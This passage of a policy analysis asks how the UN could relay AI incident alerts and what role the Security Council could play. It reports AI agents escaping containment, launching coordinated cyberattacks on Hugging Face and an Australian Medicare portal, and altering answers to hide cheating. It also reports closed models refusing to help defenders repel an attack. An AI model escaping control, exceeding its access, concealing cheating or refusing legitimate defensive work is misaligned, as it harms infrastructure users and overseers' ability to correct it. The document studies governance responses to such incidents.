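The weakest argument for universal membership is that rivals need the UN to warn each other, since the US and China have agreed to set up their own channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" on 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington. SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI and the term his government tried to put into ITU's Resolution 214. The Chinese announcement calls them AI incidents. Officials had discussed early warnings of AI threats before the summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the two governments also scheduled AI talks for November.

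If the line between Washington and Beijing works, the two countries that matter most will have little need of a UN host to reach each other, but every other country will still need one. Washington and Moscow had had a hotline since 1963, but it did not help Sweden in April 1986, when workers at a Swedish nuclear plant set off radiation alarms and their government had to ask Moscow what had happened. In the test case, a call from Washington to Beijing would reach at most one of the twelve countries.

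The UN could still be useful to the United States and China when neither wants to be the source of a warning. If American officials learned from Beijing that a Chinese company's AI agents were in African power grids, they might prefer the UN to tell the governments concerned. But they would have to trust the host to keep their role confidential.

### Where governments stand

The American position has hardened since March 2024, when the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international organisations to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the Panel's members. Kratsios told the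 Council in September 2026 that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

The agreement with China came two days after that speech and marks a real change in the US position. The United States now accepts that governments should tell each other about AI incidents, at least when it can choose which governments to tell.

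That leaves some room for a UN relay. *The UN Isn't Declining. It's Decomposing* (Patrick and Zaritsky, 2026) describes a government that supports some UN functions and lets others wither. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump Said at the UN Was Important* likewise finds that the United States does not seem ready to abandon the UN entirely. The United States has also just backed an American to run ITU again. A desk that only passes on warnings has a better chance of American support than anything labelled as governance.

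China wants a larger role for the UN. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 backs the Panel and the Global Dialogue, and calls for countries to share information on AI safety threats and develop emergency responses to them. The same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its provisional headquarters. China presents this organisation as a way to align rules and standards and help developing countries use AI. An alerting function hosted in Shanghai would probably receive even less information from American developers than one hosted by the UN.

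A state may also support a universal body but fail to report to it. China belonged to WHO in early 2003, when it withheld much of what it knew about SARS, a deadly new respiratory disease. Its support for a UN role in AI does not guarantee that it would report an accident at a Chinese company within the hour.

Unlike the UN, the European Union already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to report serious incidents. Under its AI Act, they must report to the European Commission, which can fine those that don't comply. The requirement covers American companies that offer their models in Europe. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has also called for UN members to explore a new institution for AI. The EU could therefore become a major source of notices for a UN host, if its confidentiality rules allowed the Commission to pass them on.

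The G77, the bloc of 134 developing countries, does not seem to have a common position on AI alerts. Its members have mostly asked for a say in the rules and help using the technology. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and Xinhua reports that participants proposed regional pools of AI chips. Small states have the most to gain from a free warning, but they may not want to use their limited diplomatic effort on alerts if richer countries offer nothing else. Negotiating alerts and chips in one package could win their support, but would make a quick agreement unlikely.

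Interest in AI is widespread. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

### The Paris Call and other groups of the willing

On 21 September 2026, without waiting for the UN, leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission published a short appeal for shared reporting of serious AI incidents. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability. The signers included Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan, so support extended beyond Western countries. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

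The Paris Call of 9 November offers more on alerts because companies signed it too. The text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits signers to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and describes rapid alerts as "essential to prevent cascading systemic risks". Signers also see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI. Governments and companies could share this information among themselves or with each other.

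Developers also promise to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, so the signers, who include OpenAI and Hugging Face, seem to have learned from the incidents of 2026.

The promises in the Paris Call do not create a working system. The Call sets no deadline for the first notice and names no recipient, so if OpenAI found its agents in a dozen countries, it would still have to work out whom to contact. The signers agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

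Few countries and companies have signed the Paris call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's version, published a day later, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Macron counted 18 leaders two weeks after that. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting but that the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

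| Arrangement | States taking part | Some of those missing | On incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September 2026 | 20 on the first day, plus the European Commission | United States, China, France, United Kingdom | Shared reporting of serious incidents |
| US-China channel, 25 September 2026 | 2 | Everyone else | A direct line between the two governments |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | 9 by the next day | United States, China, Australia, Germany | Rapid alerts, with no deadline or named recipient |
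| UN Global Dialogue, yearly from July 2026 | Open to all 193 UN members | None are excluded | Countries may share lessons |

Britain may add another forum. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that AI would be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to ABC News. Unlike either call, the G20 includes both the United States and China, but it leaves out most of the world.

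These groups weaken the case for having the UN handle every step of an alert, because willing states and companies can agree on incident reporting without it. They help much less with relaying alerts. Australia, which had just suffered the Medicare breach, signed the September call but was not among the first nine countries in the Paris one.

### Would a UN host without American notices be empty?

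Sceptics can argue that a universal host would be able to reach every country but would have no alerts to send. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%. Together they have roughly nine-tenths of the capacity to train the largest models, so most accidents at large developers would probably originate there. Victims can't be relied on to report incidents instead, because they may not notice them. Services Australia failed to notice an intruder for almost twelve weeks. A company that wants US government contracts might also hesitate to contact the UN against Washington's wishes.

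This is a serious objection, but American companies are a separate source of information from the US government, and they can report to an alerting body that their government has not joined. Shipping has worked this way since 1992, when the International Maritime Bureau, part of the International Chamber of Commerce, opened a piracy reporting centre in Kuala Lumpur. Captains of ships under any flag can report attacks directly to the centre at any hour, and its staff tell the nearest coastal authority and warn other ships. No treaty obliges captains to report, and many don't, because a report can mean delays and higher insurance premiums.

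AI developers have similar reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI had a reason under EU law to notify EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, and it did, but it took four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. The cases differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that a legal duty makes companies report. But the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council in September for safeguards on AI, and refusing to register an emergency number with the UN a few months later would be awkward for either company.

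Affected countries can also report what they see, even if the country where the trouble began says little. SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March 2003, after hospital staff fell ill in Hanoi and Hong Kong, although its regulations at the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The alert was valuable, but it came four months after the first cases. An AI host that depended on reports from victims would often be late too, and it might not know whose agents were responsible. Such a host could still have told other platforms in July 2026 what Hugging Face had found in its own systems.

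A host might also earn trust before the major powers fully commit. The treaty banning nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it. A provisional organisation in Vienna built the monitoring network anyway, and the network has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But this example makes a UN host for AI look more promising than it should, because the United States and China supported the organisation without ratifying the treaty. Both signed the treaty, have monitoring stations on their territory and have supplied money and data, and the United States has long been the organisation's largest funder.

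The Pacific tsunami system may be a better model for dealing with a reluctant United States. Since the 1960s, American staff in Hawaii have analysed earthquakes and sent warnings, while a UNESCO commission has brought the member countries together and organised their contact points. The Soviet Union took part during the Cold War. Each government decides what to tell its own public.

For AI, an American agency could check a report from an American developer and pass the warning to a UN watch centre, which would relay it to everyone else. That would be easier to reconcile with Kratsios's objections, because no UN official would have authority over an American company. But American officials could decide to send nothing. Governments have no reason to hide an earthquake, but they might have one to hide an accident at a leading AI company. The UN would therefore need to take reports directly from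 developers and victims, and to accept reports from China and the EU on the same terms as American ones.

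## What could the Security Council do with an AI alert?

A watch centre that issues an alert can't make a developer hand over its logs. The Security Council could order the developer's government to obtain them, because every UN member must carry out the Council's decisions. But any of the five permanent members can veto such an order, and two of them, the United States and China, are home to most of the large developers. A dispute in the Council might also delay a warning or turn it into an accusation.

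### How an alert could reach the Council

The Charter and the Council's rules of procedure offer three main routes:

- Any of the fifteen Council members can ask for a meeting, and the president, a post that rotates every month, must call one.
- Any UN member can write to the Council under Article 35 about a dispute or a situation that might cause international friction.
- Under Article 99, the Secretary-General can raise any matter that "in his opinion may threaten the maintenance of international peace and security".

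A developer cannot use any of these routes directly, but if it called the watch centre in New York, the Secretary-General could go to the Council without waiting for a government to ask. Article 99 requires only that, in the Secretary-General's opinion, the matter may threaten international peace and security, so it would not matter that nobody yet knew whose agents were responsible. Secretaries-General have openly invoked the article only a handful of times. Guterres first did so over Gaza in December 2023, after almost seven years in office. The Secretary-General can instead call the Council's president privately, which is easier and often enough.

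Under Article 27 of the Charter, a procedural decision needs any nine votes. Every other decision needs nine votes and no permanent member voting against, though an abstention does not block it. The Charter doesn't define "procedural", but the Council has long treated adding an item to its agenda as procedural. The powers that sponsored the Charter explained in 1945 that no single member should be able to prevent a discussion, since discussion does not bind anyone.

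In January 2022, Russia and China voted against holding a meeting on the Russian troops near Ukraine, but it went ahead by ten votes to two. In March 2018, a briefing on human rights in Syria did not take place because it got only eight votes, one short of the nine it needed. To keep an AI incident off the agenda, a developer's home government would therefore need six other members to vote no or abstain. In the UN's early years, a permanent member could sometimes veto the decision on whether a question was procedural, but no member has managed this "double veto" for decades.

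| Event | Who raised it | First meeting | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congo crisis, July 1960 | The Secretary-General, under Article 99 | The same day | Peacekeeping force approved overnight |
| Flight MH17 shot down over Ukraine, July 2014 | United Kingdom | The next day | Call for an investigation after four days; Russia vetoed a tribunal a year later |
| Cyberattacks on Georgia, October 2019 | Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States | After more than four months, in private | Nothing formal |
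| Nord Stream pipeline explosions, September 2022 | Russia | After four days | Russia's proposal for an inquiry failed in March 2023 |
| War in Gaza, December 2023 | The Secretary-General, under Article 99 | Two days after he invoked it | The United States vetoed a ceasefire resolution |
| Iran's missile and drone attack on Israel, April 2024 | Israel, by letter | The next day, a Sunday | No resolution |

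The Council can meet this fast because Article 28 requires each member to have a representative at UN headquarters at all times. It met quickly when everyone could see that something had happened. The Georgian case is more like an AI intrusion, because governments first spent months working out who was responsible.

### What the Council has said about AI

Britain held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States held the second in December 2024 (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). In 2023 China warned that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people (ThePrint, *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*). Russia doubted that the Council should discuss AI at all. Its deputy ambassador wanted specialists to debate the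 subject elsewhere, possibly for several years (The New Daily, 2023).

South Korea convened the next meeting, in September 2025. According to the United Nations, France's delegate said that AI must promote peace and the common good, and Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, saw "resilience" as the only way forward. At the same meeting, the United States rejected global governance of AI.

On 23 September 2026, France convened the first Council meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise that can be used for peaceful or harmful purposes, which would make AI a matter for the Council.

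The permanent members' remarks that day, as 谭 reports them, give some indication of how they would treat an alert. France wanted common rules within the UN, and Britain wanted more transparency from companies and better protection against AI accidents. China asked for cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security. The United States said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia seems to have stopped questioning the Council's right to discuss AI, but it wanted each state to decide its own controls and any dialogue to be between governments and based on consensus. A UN process on those terms would leave little room for a developer to contact a duty officer directly.

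Speakers raised the incidents of 2026. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, told ambassadors that agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, described the attack on his company, in which OpenAI's agents carried out about 17,600 actions.

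All four invited speakers wanted better reporting of AI incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio asked for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism, and that Delangue wanted companies to be required to share full records of what their agents did. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted rapid reporting and secure channels among governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a notification system for incidents that matter to global security, which was the closest of the four proposals to an alerting function.

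Australia's prime minister disclosed the Medicare breach the same day in New York, when it was already 24 September in Australia. News accounts of the Council meeting do not mention the breach, and no state appears to have brought either incident to the Council as a separate matter. Members heard about the Hugging Face attack at a general briefing, 69 days after the company disclosed it.

The Council returned to technology on 24 November 2026, in an open debate on resolving conflicts. Guterres told members they had a special duty to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also said countries should work towards the AI risk framework he had called for in Barbados the day before.

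None of these meetings seems to have produced a resolution or an agreed statement on AI. The Council has adopted broader statements on technology, including one in 2021 on its use in peacekeeping and one in October 2024 on scientific developments. These statements need the agreement of all fifteen members and are not binding. After tense negotiations, members were due to adopt a statement on terrorism with new wording on technology in September 2026, according to a UN News story in Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

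An informal group of experts on technology, peace and security met for the first time on 18 November 2026, according to the November story in Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The group may help with the Council's lack of structured access to technical expertise on AI, a gap that the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* had identified two months earlier. The think tank also found that the Council struggles to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI and has not worked out when such harm counts as a threat to peace. It recommended adapting existing tools because the permanent members do not agree enough to create a new Council body for AI.

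### Can a veto stop a technical finding?

In August 2015 the Council unanimously created a joint inquiry with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify who was carrying out chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and Islamic State for others. On 26 October 2017 they concluded that the government, Russia's ally, was responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, which had killed more than 80 people that April.

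Russia had vetoed the renewal of the inquiry two days before that report. It vetoed two more attempts in November, including a proposal for a one-month extension, and the inquiry closed. Russia complained that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples whose handling they could not fully verify. The investigators had stayed away because of the security risks, but not visiting was still a weakness. The host of an AI alerting function would face a similar complaint if it examined logs selected by a developer.

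The findings stood despite the vetoes, and the OPCW continued its separate mission to establish whether chemical weapons had been used. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name attackers itself. Russia voted against but had no veto there. The joint inquiry was vulnerable because it needed the Council to renew its mandate, so an alerting host should avoid depending on Council renewal.

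In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the mandate for the UN panel of experts that reported on violations of sanctions on North Korea, and eleven countries later set up their own monitoring team. The team can publish its findings, but it has less standing than a UN panel, and China and Russia do not take part.

Disputes can also delay the Council without a veto. It adopted its first resolution on Covid-19 on 1 July 2020, 112 days after WHO first called the disease a pandemic, partly because China wanted the text to mention WHO and the United States did not. An AI accident at an American or Chinese company could easily lead to a similar dispute. WHO kept sending information to governments throughout the delay because it did not need the Council's approval.

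The Security Council's response to Ebola is the main example of agreement among its members. More than 130 countries co-sponsored resolution 2177 in September 2014, and all fifteen Council members voted for it. It urged countries to lift travel restrictions and asked for more help. No permanent member had caused the outbreak, and the resolution required nothing that any of them opposed. But it came almost six weeks after WHO's emergency declaration, too late to serve as a first warning.

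The International Atomic Energy Agency shows how a technical body can keep the Council informed without giving it control. Since Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022, the agency has published regular updates on the plant, and its director general has briefed the Council several times. Russia cannot veto the updates, although it can reject what he tells the Council. The agency has mostly avoided saying who attacked the plant, which frustrates Ukraine but has helped its inspectors stay on site. A host for AI alerts could likewise describe what the AI agents are doing before anyone decides who is to blame.

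### Keep the Council out of the sending

In a fairly simple design, the host would send alerts under its own standing instructions, and neither the alerts nor its mandate would need a Council vote. The Secretary-General could inform the Council's president at the same time, as a courtesy. Governments would then go to the Council only if they needed a binding measure.

For most binding measures, the Council would first determine under Article 39 that the incident threatens international peace. Article 41 then lets it order steps short of force, including the interruption of "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". In an AI emergency, it could require states to disconnect the servers that agents were using, preserve evidence or give investigators access. The Council could easily justify that determination if agents were disabling hospitals in twelve countries, but would struggle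 to justify it for the Medicare breach, in which an agent took files from a statistics portal.

The Council could also act before an emergency. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism. In 2004 it required them to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. A similar resolution could require every state to make its AI developers report serious incidents to the host. This would be much quicker than a treaty and would cover all 193 UN members. But many governments disliked having fifteen countries write laws for everyone, and the United States could veto the resolution if it saw it as global governance of AI.

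Binding orders can also do harm if the Council misunderstands the technology. In *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*, Stanciuc (2026) reports Delangue's statement that leading closed models had refused to help his team fight the attack because their safeguards could not tell defenders from attackers. The team instead used an Nvidia version of an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. A hurried order to block openly available models could have taken away a tool the victim needed.

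Keeping the Council out also has drawbacks. The host would have nobody to enforce its requests, so if a government refused to make its developer share logs, the host could only report the refusal. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, could set up an inquiry, as it did in December 2016 for serious crimes in Syria, but the inquiry could not compel anyone to cooperate. Presidents and ministers might also pay less attention to a host with no formal link to the Council.

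The permanent members would still have some influence over the alerts if the Secretariat issued them. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Council's recommendation, which any permanent member can veto. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the other fourteen Council members supported him. A Secretary-General hoping for another term might hesitate to offend a permanent member, which is another reason to let the duty officer send the first alert without asking for approval.

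### When nobody knows whether the AI is military

The UN has divided its work on AI between civilian and military uses. The General Assembly limited the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue to "the non-military domain" and excluded "artificial intelligence for military purposes". Whether an AI system is excluded can depend on which phrase is applied, because "domain" could refer to where the system is active, while "purposes" refers to what it is for.

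| Who runs the agents | Where they are active | May the Panel assess the incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A company | Hospitals | Yes |
| A company | An air force network | Doubtful; a cautious reading would keep it out |
| An army | Hospitals | Probably not |
| Nobody knows | Hospitals | Unclear |

The last row is the most difficult for an alerting function. When the source is unknown, governments most need independent experts, but the Panel's authority to act is also least certain. A government that wanted to keep the Panel away could suggest that another country's army was involved. An army could also pass off an operation that went wrong as a company's accident, at least until somebody saw the logs.

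Guterres told the Council in November that the line between civilian and military uses of AI was blurring. The UN has separate work on military uses. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) describes a centre that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research set up in summer 2026 with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The centre was due to launch a forum on military AI in October. Support from all five permanent members is unusual and could make the centre a good source of experts. But its director was vague about what the forum would do and did not list handling incidents among its tasks.

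The limits in the resolution apply to the Panel and the Dialogue, but would not apply to a watch centre acting on the Secretary-General's instructions. In its first alert, the centre can report that AI agents are active in hospital networks without saying whether a company or an army sent them. The experts on its rota should work for the centre in a personal capacity, even if some also belong to the Panel, so that they could continue if the agents turned out to be military.

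When the General Assembly reviews the Panel's mandate in 2027, it could also add a rule that an incident counts as civilian until a government confirms that its armed forces run the agents. Some governments would probably object to outsiders studying what might be a secret operation. But without such a rule, any government could stop the Panel's work by suggesting that an incident might be military.

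### The test case with an American developer

Suppose the watch centre in New York already has its instructions and specialists, and the developer in the test case is American. At hour 1, the duty officer sends an unconfirmed alert to the twelve governments. The Council has no part in this, so it makes no difference whether the United States holds its presidency that month.

By hour 24, one of the twelve governments has written to the Council. Members could meet on Sunday afternoon, as they did after Iran's attack on Israel, though Monday is more likely. The United States would need six allies to block the meeting and would probably let it happen, then say that its own agencies are handling the matter. The Council could invite the developer's chief executive to speak. The executive might add little, with lawyers watching, to what the specialists have already learned by phone.

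By day 7, the affected governments want the full logs. They propose a resolution ordering the United States to provide them, and the United States vetoes it. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but members rarely observe the rule. The United States would also deny being a party to a company's accident. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, so American diplomats would at least have to defend the veto in public.

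The affected governments might do better to ask the US government privately for help. It can put far more pressure on an American company than the UN can, and it may be willing to help if nobody is trying to order it to. If the developer were Chinese, the same would apply to the Chinese government. The watch centre keeps sending updates during the diplomatic talks.

### The test case with an unknown source

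Now suppose no developer calls. A national cyber team finds the agents in a hospital network and reports them to the watch centre, and eleven other countries soon find the same traces. The first alert lists those traces and gives the source as unknown.

By hour 24, officials in some of the twelve countries suspect a rival state. If one of these countries decides it is under armed attack, it may claim a right of self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter, which requires it to report to the Council any action it takes. Retaliation against the wrong country could do more damage than the agents. The Secretary-General therefore has a stronger reason to go to the Council early than when a company has already admitted responsibility. At a private meeting, members could deny involvement or ask for time to check their own laboratories. The denials might be false, but most of the twelve countries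 have no direct line to a rival like the one between Washington and Beijing.

The watch centre should give every government the same technical description and refuse to guess who is responsible. Some governments will still cite its alert as proof against a rival. The centre's specialists can keep working, but the Panel's members may still be debating whether they are allowed to continue.

By day 7, the Council might or might not act. After the Nord Stream explosions, Russia asked it to set up an international inquiry, but only three members voted in favour and the other twelve abstained, many because they preferred to wait for the national investigations already under way. A request for all states to search their networks, keep logs and share traces would have a better chance because, much like the Ebola resolution, it would not involve accusing anyone. The sponsors would have to move quickly,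 because the source may become public within days, as it did after the Hugging Face attack, and a permanent member may then want to defend a company.
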